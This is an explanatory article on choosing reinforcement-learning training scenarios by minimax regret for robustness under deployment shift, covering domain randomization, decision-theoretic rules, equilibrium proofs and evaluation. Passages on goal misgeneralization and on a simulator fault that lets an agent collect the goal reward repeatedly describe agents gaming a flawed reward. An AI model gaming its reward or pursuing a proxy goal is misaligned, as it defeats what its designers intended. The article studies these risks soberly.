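# Choosing training scenarios by regret for robustness under deployment shift

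## Training scenarios and deployment shift

Regret-based scenario selection is a family of methods for training machine-learning systems to work under conditions that differ from those of their training. Designers train a system on examples or simulated situations, then deploy it where some situations are more common than they were in training and others are new. They cannot list all of these situations in advance, but they can at least partly control the mix of situations in training. Regret is one criterion for choosing that mix. It is the gap between the best result achievable in a situation and the result the system gets there. The criterion comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the design of training environments.

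### Policy, reward and return

Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In a maze, the observation might be the few squares around the agent, the actions are steps and turns, and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines the agent's next action from what it has observed.

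The return is the total reward that a policy collects in one run. Designers usually discount it by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal counts as 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.55 after 60, so shorter routes give higher returns. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes γ as controlling how far-sighted the agent is, since only immediate rewards matter when γ is near 0. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the average return.

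The policy then goes into use, often with no further learning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives practical reasons. The algorithms of the time made too many mistakes and needed too much experience to learn safely in the real world, and in high-stakes uses engineers would have to repeat an expensive audit after every update. A policy that stops learning at release depends entirely on what its training scenarios contained.

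### The scenario space

A designer can describe a great many situations without listing them, as in the mazes of Dennis and colleagues. The simulator fixes the rules of movement and the reward, but not the positions of the obstacles, the goal and the agent's start. These positions are its free parameters. One complete setting of them is a scenario, in this case a single playable maze, and the set of all settings is the scenario space. (Many papers call a scenario a "level", after video games.) Even a ten-by-ten grid, with each square either open or blocked, has 2^100 wall layouts (more than 10^30), not counting the choice of start and goal.

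Other simulators have other parameters. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) trains simulated four-legged robots on terrain described by eight numbers, including slope steepness, stair height and trench width. A scenario space can also be a list. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) uses about 100,000 recorded traffic scenes, and the only parameter is the number that identifies the scene. For a language model, a scenario is a prompt or a task.

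Dennis and colleagues define an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process as a tuple ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩. A, O and S are the sets of actions, observations and states, and Θ is the set of free parameters, which an ordinary decision process lacks. T gives the probabilities of the next state and depends on the free parameters, I maps a state to what the agent observes, R gives the reward, and γ is the discount factor. Each choice of θ from Θ gives one scenario, in which a policy π has the expected return V(π, θ). A training distribution P gives each θ a probability P(θ), and the average return in training is the sum of P(θ) · V(π, θ) over all θ. Deployment shift means that the distribution in deployment, Q, differs from P.

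### Three kinds of deployment shift

In a frequency shift, the scenarios in deployment are ones that training covered well, but they occur in different proportions. A maze generator might put the goal in the left half of the grid in 90% of training mazes, while the mazes in deployment have it on the left and right equally often. Similarly, a language model might be trained on 90% programming prompts and 10% medical prompts, then adopted by a hospital where those proportions are reversed. If training produced mediocre performance on the less common scenarios, that weakness affects more of the results once those scenarios become more common.

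In a rare-scenario shift, deployment includes scenarios that the generator can produce but almost never does. Suppose a generator blocks each square of the ten-by-ten grid with probability 1/4. A given row then forms a wall with a single gap about once in 35,000 mazes, and two given rows both do so about once in 1.2 billion. An architect's floor plan has many such walls. Four Rooms, one of the test mazes of Dennis and colleagues, is an example of this shift. Its number of obstacles was ordinary for training, but random placement was unlikely to arrange them that way.

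A rare scenario for a language model might be a question about a child's dose of medicine, written in a mixture of two languages, with the weight in an obsolete unit. If one query in a million is like that, a test of 10,000 queries has a 1% chance of containing any, while ten million queries in deployment will contain about ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) treats this difference in scale as a separate cause of missed failures, since it matters even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. How finely scenarios are divided also matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), rewording a harmful query without changing its meaning changed the probability of a harmful answer, so the result for one query did not reliably predict the model's behaviour on similar queries.

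Mathematically, frequency shifts and rare-scenario shifts are both changes from a training distribution P to a deployment distribution Q over the same scenario space. In practice, they differ in whether training drew the affected scenarios often enough for the policy to learn from them. A scenario of probability p is missing from N independent draws with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 37% for p = 1/10,000 and N = 10,000.

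An out-of-space shift introduces scenarios that no setting of the free parameters can describe. A simulator that has only walls can't produce a maze with locked doors. A language model trained only on written conversations faces a similar shift when a company connects it to a live payments system, whose error codes and half-finished transactions appear in none of its training prompts. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes interpolation, where the test parameters lie within the limits of training, from extrapolation, where they lie outside. A single test often involves both. For example, a maze may have a familiar density of walls on a grid larger than any in training.

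### What a choice of scenarios can reach

Frequency shifts and rare-scenario shifts stay inside Θ, so a designer can address them by giving the neglected scenarios more weight, even without knowing Q. A policy that does well in every scenario in Θ also does well under every mixture of them, because an average can't fall below its lowest term. It is harder to find the neglected scenarios and to make sure the reward is right in them. In the theory part of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) assume that a designer can train in the decisive scenarios after identifying them, and that the reward signal there is reliable.

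A scenario outside Θ has probability zero under every possible P, so reweighting can't reach it. Success there depends on whether skills learned inside Θ happen to transfer. The *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* notes that it is easy to construct cases where transfer is impossible without strong knowledge of the new scenarios, so any hope of transfer requires a further assumption about what the old and new scenarios have in common.

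Small departures from the training scenarios often cause little trouble. Dennis and colleagues tested agents in mazes with more or fewer obstacles than in training. Agents from all the training methods coped, although those trained by the method that sought out the lowest returns did significantly worse with 50 obstacles. Still, results on familiar scenarios don't reliably predict results on new ones. Gilewicz and colleagues found that two training schemes for one of their robots, the Unitree Go1, did about equally well on random terrain of the kind used in training, with success rates of 61.6% and 62.3%. On staircases, slopes, trenches and other structured terrain absent from training, the rates were 38.6% and 45.8%.

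### Domain randomization and the arithmetic of averages

Domain randomization draws training scenarios at random from a fixed distribution, often a uniform one. Koprulu and colleagues call it the default for reinforcement learning. Dennis and colleagues trace its logic to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which someone with no reason to think one case more likely than another should treat them as equally likely.

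Domain randomization has worked in practice. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look like one more variation. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers first calibrate the simulator against the physical system so that the random variation covers what the real world will do. The policy then learns to maximize its average return over the random simulators.

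A policy can come close to the best possible average in training and still do badly in deployment. Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0, without discounting, and one training scenario in 10,000 needs a different behaviour from all the rest. Policy A succeeds in every scenario and averages 1, while policy B fails only in the exceptional one and averages 0.9999. Training that stops within 0.0001 of the best possible average may produce either policy. If the exceptional scenario makes up half of all cases in deployment, A still averages 1 but B averages 0.5.

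The signal that might correct B is also weak. In training rounds of 256 scenarios, the number Gilewicz and colleagues use, the exceptional scenario appears about once every 39 rounds, and even then it is only one of the 256. Noise obscures its effect. When a policy succeeds 90% of the time, the result of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.3, and it takes about nine million runs to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.0001.

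Experiments show the same weakness at frequencies far above 1 in 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese nearly always lay in the top left corner, and varied the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Under domain randomization, the agents kept heading for the corner wherever the cheese was, unless that share was at least about 1 in 10. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal that happened to fit its training scenarios. In a second environment, a share of 1 in 100 was enough to prevent this, so the threshold varies by environment.

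Structures that are rare in training also cause more obvious failures. Dennis and colleagues tested agents in two hand-drawn mazes with long, winding routes, called Labyrinth and Maze. Agents trained by domain randomization never reached the goal, while agents trained with the regret-based method reached it in 40% of trials in Labyrinth and 18% in Maze. Both methods could produce the useful scenarios because they placed obstacles in the same simulator, but random placement hardly ever did.

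### Letting the training distribution adapt

Unsupervised environment design (UED) replaces the fixed distribution with one that changes as the policy does. The designer supplies the simulator and its free parameters, and an algorithm uses the current policy to produce a distribution of scenarios for the policy's next round of training. *SPADE* (2026), a work on synthetic environments, reserves the term for methods that generate new scenarios, but Koprulu and colleagues also apply it to selection from their fixed list of traffic scenes, and this wider use is now common.

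In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) express the contrast between domain randomization and adaptive methods as an update rule. Domain randomization uses the same distribution p(k) over scenarios in every training round k. An adaptive method computes p(k+1) from p(k) and the training record so far, such as returns or success rates. This creates a feedback loop in which the policy's results determine its next scenarios, and those scenarios determine the next policy. The same rule can therefore produce different training distributions for different learners, and a network that is losing its ability to learn may keep receiving scenarios it can no longer learn from.

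One reason to adapt the choice of scenarios during training is efficiency. With uniform sampling, much of the training goes to scenarios that the policy has already mastered or can't yet begin to solve. In Koprulu and colleagues' driving simulator, adaptive selection reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than domain randomization and cut training time by 77%. These results don't show how the policies would compare on rare scenes.

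Part of the gain may also come from a better choice of terrain difficulty rather than from adaptation. Gilewicz and colleagues compared fourteen training schemes on five robots, and domain randomization over the full range of terrain was never among the best. Two schemes that also kept a fixed distribution, but made the terrain easier, often were. On the Go1, these two succeeded on 61.6% and 61.2% of moderately difficult random terrains, compared with 34.9% for full-range randomization. So if an adaptive method beats only a badly chosen fixed distribution, we can't conclude that adaptation made the difference.

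Every scheme, fixed or adaptive, determines how much weight each scenario gets. Low return can mean that the agent needs more practice on a scenario, but it can also mean that the scenario is impossible. When Dennis and colleagues rewarded a scenario generator for lowering the agent's return, the generator learned to build mazes with unreachable goals, which are useless for training. Regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's return, so it is zero for an impossible maze.

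## What regret is and what minimizing the worst regret guarantees

The regret of a policy π in a scenario θ is

Regret(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return and the maximum runs over every policy π′ that the agent could follow. Regret is never negative, because π is one of those policies, and it is zero when no policy could do better in θ. The comparison policy can differ from one scenario to the next. It may turn left at the first junction in one maze and right in another, even when the two junctions look identical to the agent and no single policy could do both. In that case some regret remains however long training lasts.

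Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes an action's maximum regret as the most it falls short of the best action in any possible state of the world. In bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, regret is the reward the learner loses along the way. Dennis and colleagues trace both uses to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. In environment design, regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a given scenario.

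Under a fixed distribution of scenarios, the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average regret. This is because the average regret of a policy π equals the average of the best returns possible in each scenario minus the average return of π, and the best returns don't depend on π. Using regret instead of return makes a difference only when the designer considers the worst scenario instead of the average.

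### Three rules for choosing under ignorance

In a decision under ignorance, the decision maker knows the possible states of the world but not their probabilities. A designer who doesn't know the deployment distribution Q faces such a decision, with policies as the options and scenarios as the states. Nearly everyone agrees that the designer should reject a policy if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in some. This principle, called dominance, seldom narrows the choice to one policy, because most policies do better than others in some scenarios and worse in others.

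Laplace's rule, the idea behind domain randomization, selects the policy with the highest average return across equally weighted scenarios. Abraham Wald's maximin rule selects the policy with the highest worst-case return, max_π min_θ V(π, θ). Savage's minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, min_π max_θ Regret(π, θ).

An example with three kinds of maze shows how they differ. Kind A is common, kind B is rare but solvable, and kind C is unsolvable. Policy P1 takes the fastest route in A and gets lost in B. Policy P2 is a little slow, so discounting reduces its return somewhat, but it reaches every goal that can be reached.

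| | A | B | C | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | | | |
| Best return | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | | |
| Return of P1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 (in B) |
| Return of P2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.2 (in B) |

The average favours P1, because P2's gain of 0.8 in B counts for only 0.008 after weighting, while its loss of 0.1 in A counts for 0.098. Worst-case return can't separate the two policies, because both get 0 in C, as any policy would. Minimax regret favours P2.

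*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse the maximin and minimax regret rules, although they agree only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best return is the same in every scenario. Regret is then a constant minus the return, so the lowest return and the largest regret occur in the same scenario. Without C, the best return in the example is always 1, and both rules favour P2. Adding C, a single unsolvable maze, makes the maximin rule useless for choosing between the policies.

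Savage called Wald's maximin rule "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that it can lead someone to ignore any amount of evidence. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* gives a medical example. A planner knows the success rate of an old treatment and has trial results for a new one. As long as the new treatment might be worse, the maximin rule gives everyone the old one, even if every patient in the trial recovered. If the new treatment's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment has the better observed record. But minimax regret can also ignore the data. Manski lists a result by Stoye (2009) in which this happens when patients differ in a continuous characteristic, such as age, and the planner assumes nothing about how results at one value bear on results at another.

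### Milnor's comparison

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by listing properties a reasonable rule might have and checking which rules satisfy them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, restates several of these properties and notes which rules violate them. The first three rows below are based on his account, and the last follows from the formulas.

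| Property | Equal-weight average | Worst-case return | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding another policy doesn't change how the existing ones rank | yes | yes | no |
| Splitting a scenario into two identical ones doesn't change the ranking | no | yes | yes |
| A policy that is never worse and sometimes better ranks higher | yes | no | no |
| Adding the same bonus to every policy's return in one scenario doesn't change the ranking | yes | no | yes |

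The second row matters for domain randomization because the effect of equal weights depends on what the designer counts as one scenario. If the designer lists A, B and C as three scenarios and gives each a probability of 1/3, P2 has the higher average, 0.57 against 0.33. If the designer instead counts 98 slightly different mazes of kind A and one each of B and C, equal weights give the frequencies in the example, and P1 has the higher average. Similarly, a generator that draws uniformly over wall layouts produces a different distribution of mazes from one that first draws the number of walls uniformly.

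Gustafsson proves that giving up Laplace's rule removes this problem only if one also gives up some other plausible property. Suppose one option has returns (2, 1) in two scenarios and another has (1, 2). They rank equally by symmetry. Splitting the second scenario in two changes the returns to (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). If splitting doesn't affect rankings, the two options still rank equally. If adding options doesn't affect existing rankings either, they remain equal when we add a third option with returns (2, 2, 1). The third option ranks equally with (1, 2, 2) by symmetry, so by transitivity it also ranks equally with (2, 1, 1). This contradicts strict dominance, because (2, 2, 1) is better than (2, 1, 1) in one scenario and worse in none. Minimax regret avoids the contradiction because it lacks two of the properties used in the proof, strict dominance and the rule that added options don't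 change existing rankings.

Minimax regret lacks strict dominance because improvements outside a policy's worst scenario do not affect its ranking. A policy with returns of 0.95, 0.8 and 0 is better than P2, but the two rank equally because both have a largest regret of 0.2. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight desirable properties and notes that none of the common rules has all of them. It gives conditions on the decision problem under which an iterated version of minimax regret has all eight, and uses examples to show that these conditions are necessary.

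### From rules to training scenarios

Each rule corresponds to a way of choosing training scenarios for the current policy. Under domain randomization with the frequencies above, 98 of every 100 training mazes are of kind A, regardless of the current policy.

Against P1, an adversary that minimizes return can choose either B or C, since P1 gets 0 in both. If it chooses B and the policy improves there, C becomes the only scenario with a return of 0. The adversary then always chooses C, where the policy learns nothing because no action changes the result. Against P2, it chooses C from the start. Dennis and colleagues saw the same thing with a simulated one-legged robot when the adversary could apply forces to its joints as strong as the robot's own. The adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's return stayed at zero for the rest of training.

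An adversary that maximizes regret chooses B against P1, whose regret there is 1. It also chooses B against P2, whose regret is 0.2 in B and 0.1 in A. If training then raises P2's return in B from 0.8 to 0.95, P2's regret in B falls to 0.05, and the adversary chooses A instead. It has no reason to choose C, where regret is always zero.

Dennis and colleagues show that this link between decision rules and scenario selection is general. One policy totally dominates another if its lowest return is above the other's highest. With finitely many scenarios and deterministic policies, a ranking of policies is equivalent to a ranking by average return, under a scenario distribution that can depend on the policy, if and only if it meets two conditions. The ranking must place a policy above another whenever the first totally dominates the second, and it must treat two policies as equal if both always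 get the same fixed return.

The proof relies on the fact that a suitable distribution can give a policy any average return between its lowest and highest, so one can assign the averages in whatever order the ranking requires. For minimax regret, the distribution mixes the policy's highest-regret scenario with a baseline distribution, in proportions that make the average return equal a constant minus the suitably scaled largest regret. The theorem is about ranking finished policies, and a network may not learn well from a distribution that ranks them correctly.

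### What a low maximum regret guarantees

Suppose a policy's largest regret across the scenarios in Θ is r. Its average regret under any deployment distribution Q over Θ is at most r, because an average can't exceed its largest term. Its average return is therefore within r of the average return from using the best policy for each scenario. The bound is tight because Q might put all its weight on the worst scenario. Minimizing the largest regret therefore gives the best possible guarantee of this kind when all we know about Q is that it stays inside Θ.

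In the example, P2 loses at most 0.2 under any mixture of A, B and C, while P1 can lose 1. Whether P2 is the better choice depends on the size of the shift. If C stays at 1% and B has share b in deployment, the average regret of P1 is b, and that of P2 is 0.1 × (0.99 − b) + 0.2 × b, or 0.099 + 0.1b. P2 is therefore better only if b is above 0.11, meaning that B makes up more than 11% of deployment, compared with 1% in training.

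The guarantee is relative to the best achievable return, so a policy with zero regret still gets a return of 0 if every maze in deployment is unsolvable.

Dennis and colleagues prove a stronger result for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Suppose every successful return lies between S_min and S_max, every failed return lies between F_min and F_max, and the gap G = S_min − F_max is positive. Suppose also that S_max − S_min and F_max − F_min are both smaller than G. If some policy π* succeeds in every scenario where success is possible, then every minimax regret policy does too.

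The proof starts with π*, which succeeds in every solvable scenario, so its regret there is at most S_max − S_min. In an unsolvable scenario every policy fails, so the regret of π* is at most F_max − F_min. Both bounds are below G, so the largest regret of π* is too. The largest regret of a minimax regret policy is by definition no higher, so it is also below G. But a policy that fails in a solvable scenario has a regret of at least S_min − F_max = G there, so a minimax regret policy can't fail in any solvable scenario.

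If successful returns range from 0.8 to 1 and failures get 0, the example meets the conditions, because the spread among successful returns is 0.2 and the gap between the lowest success and a failure is 0.8. P2 is the policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

Dennis and colleagues give small examples in which the other rules don't have this property. In one example, one policy gets 0 in both scenarios, while another gets 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Success is possible only in the first scenario, but the maximin rule chooses the policy that never succeeds, because its worst score is 0 and the other policy's is −1.

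The example about averages has five scenarios and counts a score of 75 or more as success. A reliable policy scores 75 in every scenario, while each of five specialists scores 0 in a different scenario and 100 in the other four. Under equal weights, every specialist averages 80 and beats the reliable policy. Exactly one specialist scores 0 in each scenario, so the average across the five specialists is 80 under any weights, and at least one of them averages 80 or more. No fixed training distribution would therefore make the reliable policy the best on average. Under minimax regret, the reliable policy is preferred to any single specialist because its largest regret is 25, while each specialist's is 100.

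This comparison assumes that the agent can't choose among the specialists at random. If it picks one of the five at random at the start of each run, its expected return is 80 in every scenario and its regret is 20, lower than the reliable policy's 25. Minimax regret then selects an agent that fails one run in five. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires every return to count clearly as a success or a failure, and the expected return of a policy that succeeds only some of the time is neither.

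The condition on the spread also excludes many ordinary rewards. If reaching the goal after t steps earns 0.99^t and failure earns 0, the spread is smaller than the gap only when every success earns more than 0.5, which requires every success to come within 68 steps. In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, an agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of at most T, earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T. Success can earn from 0.1 to nearly 1, so the spread is far larger than the gap.

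Minimizing the worst regret can mean choosing a policy that fails in a solvable maze. Suppose the best possible return is 1 in a short maze and 0.3 in a long one. One policy solves both, but slowly in the short maze, and gets 0.6 and 0.3. Another gets 1 in the short maze but never solves the long one, so it gets 0 there. The first policy's largest regret is 0.4 and the second's is 0.3, so the second is chosen under minimax regret.

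### Training as a game

Regret-based training is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. One player chooses the policy π, the other (the adversary) chooses the scenario θ, and the adversary's payoff is Regret(π, θ). The policy player can train on the ordinary reward, because the best return in a given scenario is fixed, so raising the policy's return there lowers its regret by the same amount. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

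If P1 and P2 are the only policies available, P2 and scenario B form an equilibrium. The adversary gets 0.2 in B and can't get more against P2 in any other scenario, while switching to P1 would raise the regret in B to 1. Now suppose the adversary is rewarded for low return instead of high regret. If it chooses C, every policy is in equilibrium with it, including one that only bumps into walls, so reaching equilibrium in this game guarantees nothing about what the policy has learned.

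In the regret game, nobody knows the best return in a newly generated maze, so Dennis and colleagues add a second agent, the antagonist, and use its return instead. It learns alongside the trained policy (the protagonist) and the adversary. Dennis and colleagues' second theorem is that the protagonist is a minimax regret policy if all three are in Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and adversary together form a best response to the protagonist. The second condition means that these two couldn't gain even by changing their choices at the same time.

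To prove this, treat the antagonist and adversary as one player, whose choice y consists of a comparison policy and a scenario. Let u(π, y) be the comparison policy's return in that scenario minus the return of π. For a given π, the highest value of u is the largest regret of π. If π* and y* are the equilibrium choices and π is any other policy, then

max_y u(π, y) ≥ u(π, y*) ≥ u(π*, y*) = max_y u(π*, y).

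The first step holds because a maximum is at least as large as any particular value. The second holds because π* is a best response to y*, and the last because y* is a best response to π*. So no policy has a lower maximum regret than π*.

The premise about joint choices is essential. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist both follow P1 and the adversary chooses C. None of the three can gain by changing alone. The antagonist can't do better in C because it is unsolvable, and the adversary's payoff would be zero in any other maze because both agents get the same return there. The protagonist's measured regret is zero everywhere, but its true regret in B is 1. That regret would be measured only if the antagonist learned to solve B and the adversary started choosing B.

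Without this premise, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every scenario. At equilibrium, measured regret can't be positive in the chosen scenario, because the protagonist could copy the antagonist. It can't be positive in any other scenario either, because the adversary would have chosen that one instead. This guarantee is useful only if the antagonist is good. In their maze experiments, versions of the method that broke the premise did worse than the original.

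### Whether the premises hold

These guarantees cover only scenarios in Θ. The designer can enlarge Θ, but this can lower returns in common scenarios. Suppose we add a scenario D with a best return of 1, in which P1 and P2 both get 0, and a policy P3 that gets 0.7 in A, B and D. Minimax regret now selects P3, whose largest regret is 0.3. P3 gets 0.2 less than P2 in every common maze, and if D never occurs in deployment, that loss brings no benefit. Dennis and colleagues accept that their approach may be unnecessary when a designer has an accurate model of the test conditions or can easily list the important cases.

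Regret also depends on the reward being correct. Suppose a fault in the simulator lets an agent collect the goal reward five times in one rare maze by stepping on and off the goal. Without discounting, the best return there is 5, and a policy that reaches the goal and stops gets 1. Its regret is 4, higher than anything possible in the other mazes, so the adversary keeps choosing this maze until the policy learns to collect the reward repeatedly. Domain randomization would rarely sample this maze. Selecting scenarios by regret can therefore make a rare error in the reward more harmful than random selection would.

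The adversary must also find the worst scenario. If its search never reaches B, the largest regret it finds for P1 is 0, and training won't correct P1's regret on B. The equilibrium theorem excludes this problem by assuming that the adversary plays a best response, which is by definition the best choice in all of Θ. In a space of 10^30 mazes, neither a learned generator nor a random search can check that it has found the maximum.

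Finally, training may never reach equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents doesn't always converge. For example, suppose a robot uses the same step height x, between 0 and 1, on smooth and rough ground. Its regret is x on smooth ground and 1 − x on rough ground, so the minimax choice is x = 1/2. The adversary gradually increases the share of whichever ground gives the robot more regret, while the robot gradually adjusts x to suit the current mix. When rough ground is common, x rises above 1/2. The robot then has more regret on smooth ground, so the adversary increases the share of smooth ground, and x eventually falls below 1/2. The two can keep circling the equilibrium without settling there.

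Stopping training at an arbitrary moment may therefore leave the robot with a step height far from 1/2. In practice, training can at best approximate the minimax choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approximate case in their work on goal misgeneralization.

### Objections from decision theory

The statistician Herman Chernoff argued in 1954 that minimax regret has a serious flaw, because adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose policy M gets returns of 0.6 in scenario X and 0.3 in scenario Y, and policy N gets 0.2 and 0.6. If these are the only policies, the best return is 0.6 in both scenarios. M's largest regret is 0.3 and N's is 0.4, so the rule selects M. Now add policy K, which gets 0 in X and 0.9 in Y. The best return in Y rises to 0.9, which raises M's largest regret to 0.6. N's is still 0.4, so the rule now selects N. The rule doesn't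 select K itself, because K's largest regret is 0.6.

Comparing policies only two at a time would avoid this, but it can produce a cycle in which no policy is best. Suppose policies A, B and C have returns of (1, 0.5, 0.1), (0, 1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.2, 1) in three scenarios. If the policy with the smaller maximum regret wins each comparison, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Decision theorists disagree about how much this matters. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski notes that Chernoff gave no argument beyond his own view that an undesirable option shouldn't influence the choice among the rest. Binmore (2009) sides with Chernoff. Manski follows Sen (1993), who held that satisfying such an axiom isn't in itself a sound basis for judging a rule, and concludes that the violation is no reason to dismiss minimax regret.

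K is arguably relevant because it shows that a return of 0.9 was possible in Y, which makes M's 0.3 look worse. Most additions also have no effect. Minimax regret satisfies an axiom, discussed in *Maximin Safety* (2015), under which adding an option that is never strictly the best in any state leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. Adding a dominated policy therefore can't reverse a choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports that Stoye gives eight axioms that together imply minimax regret, so the rule has its own axiomatic justification for anyone who accepts a weaker condition on added options. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps this weaker condition in its axioms for a dynamically consistent version of the rule.

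The stronger condition also has a drawback. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) uses four axioms by Arrow and Hurwicz to argue against both Laplace's rule and minimax regret. But it also reports their result that, under some regularity assumptions, these axioms make the choice depend only on the best and worst result of each option. In the maze example, those are 1 and 0 for P1, and 0.9 and 0 for P2. A rule limited to these numbers can't count P2's success on B in its favor.

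In theory, regret compares a policy with every policy the agent could follow, and that set doesn't change during training. In practice, regret is estimated by comparing the policy with an antagonist or some other reference. If a better reference raises the estimate of the best return in some scenarios but not in others, the ranking of two policies by worst-case regret may reverse, although neither policy has changed.

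Chernoff also doubted that differences in utility measure regret, since nobody had shown that a fall from 5 to 3 is equivalent to a fall from 11 to 9. Minimax regret does depend on how the designer scales rewards across scenarios. If the designer multiplies every reward in A by 11, P2's regret there rises from 0.1 to 1.1. P1's largest regret is still 1, so the rule now selects P1. A maze designer who gives larger rewards on larger grids makes this kind of choice, perhaps without noticing.

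The other two rules also need a common scale, because an average adds returns from different scenarios and the maximin rule compares them. Minimax regret is less demanding than the maximin rule in one respect, since it isn't affected by a bonus that every policy receives in a given scenario. Dividing regret by the best return would put all solvable scenarios on the same scale, but it would treat trivial and disastrous failures alike and exaggerate small losses in scenarios where little was achievable. Someone still has to decide how bad a failure in one scenario is compared with a failure in another.

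The most important practical objection to minimax regret is that it does not use known probabilities. If the deployment frequencies are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, choosing P2 over P1 lowers the average return by 0.09 per run, or 90,000 units over a million runs. Savage himself published axioms in 1954 that imply maximizing expected utility under the chooser's own probabilities. A designer who is sure of Q should maximize the average return under Q.

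Designers usually know something about Q, but not everything. Manski describes hybrid rules for this situation, including one that minimizes the largest average regret over the distributions the designer considers possible. Suppose C stays at 1% of deployment. If the designer is confident that B will make up at most 5%, the largest average regret is 0.05 for P1 and 0.104 for P2, so P1 is better. If B might make up as much as 30%, the figures are 0.3 and 0.129, so P2 is better.

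*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) also gives each distribution a weight. The designer multiplies the average regret under each distribution by its weight, then takes the largest value. If a 5% share of B has a weight of 1 and a 30% share has a smaller weight w, P2 is the better choice only when w is above about 0.35.

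## How robustness to deployment shift is measured

Training at best approximates the minimax regret policy, so researchers have to test how robust the resulting policy is. They usually freeze the policy, run it in a set of test scenarios and count how often it succeeds. The choice of test scenarios determines which kind of deployment shift the result covers and can change which training method looks best.

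### Hand-designed scenarios and extended parameters

Three hand-designed mazes, Labyrinth and Maze from Dennis and colleagues and another called 16 Rooms, measure performance under a rare-scenario shift if the training generator can place as many walls as they contain. Later studies have reused such mazes, partly because anyone can see what solving Labyrinth involves.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) raises two objections to this practice. Hand-designed scenarios are arbitrary, so results on them don't represent performance in general. They also don't test a central claim of UED, that it makes agents robust in the worst solvable scenarios. In the paper's maze experiments, most training methods did about equally well on the hand-designed set but differed clearly on the worst mazes in a large random sample.

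Another kind of test sets a parameter outside its training range, which is an out-of-space shift if Θ contains only the values used in training. Dennis and colleagues did this with mazes that had unusual numbers of obstacles. They also did it with a one-legged robot, changing its mass and friction after training that had varied only the forces on its joints.

Many papers call any held-out test "out-of-distribution", even when its scenarios lie inside the scenario space. The structured terrain of Gilewicz and colleagues includes scenarios both inside and outside that space. It has seven families of terrain at four strengths each, with 64 instances of every combination. Downward stairs with steps of up to 8 cm are within the training limits, although uniform sampling almost never produces them on otherwise flat ground. Upward stairs with steps of 6 or 8 cm exceed the limit of 5 cm, and the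 training generator doesn't include regular waves. The average over the whole set combines rare-scenario and out-of-space shifts, so one can't tell from a low score which of them caused it.

The same test can also be a different shift for different policies, depending on the range each was trained on. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tests policies in 15 fixed environments with shifted physical parameters. Only the broader training ranges overlap with these environments, but they didn't consistently give better results.

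### Average success on fresh samples

A simple alternative is to draw new scenarios at random and average the results. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) tests the policy on 4,096 uniformly sampled simulator settings and reports the share in which its return passes a threshold. With this many settings, the standard error of the share is at most 0.8 percentage points. The share also depends on the threshold, which the paper chooses separately for each environment.

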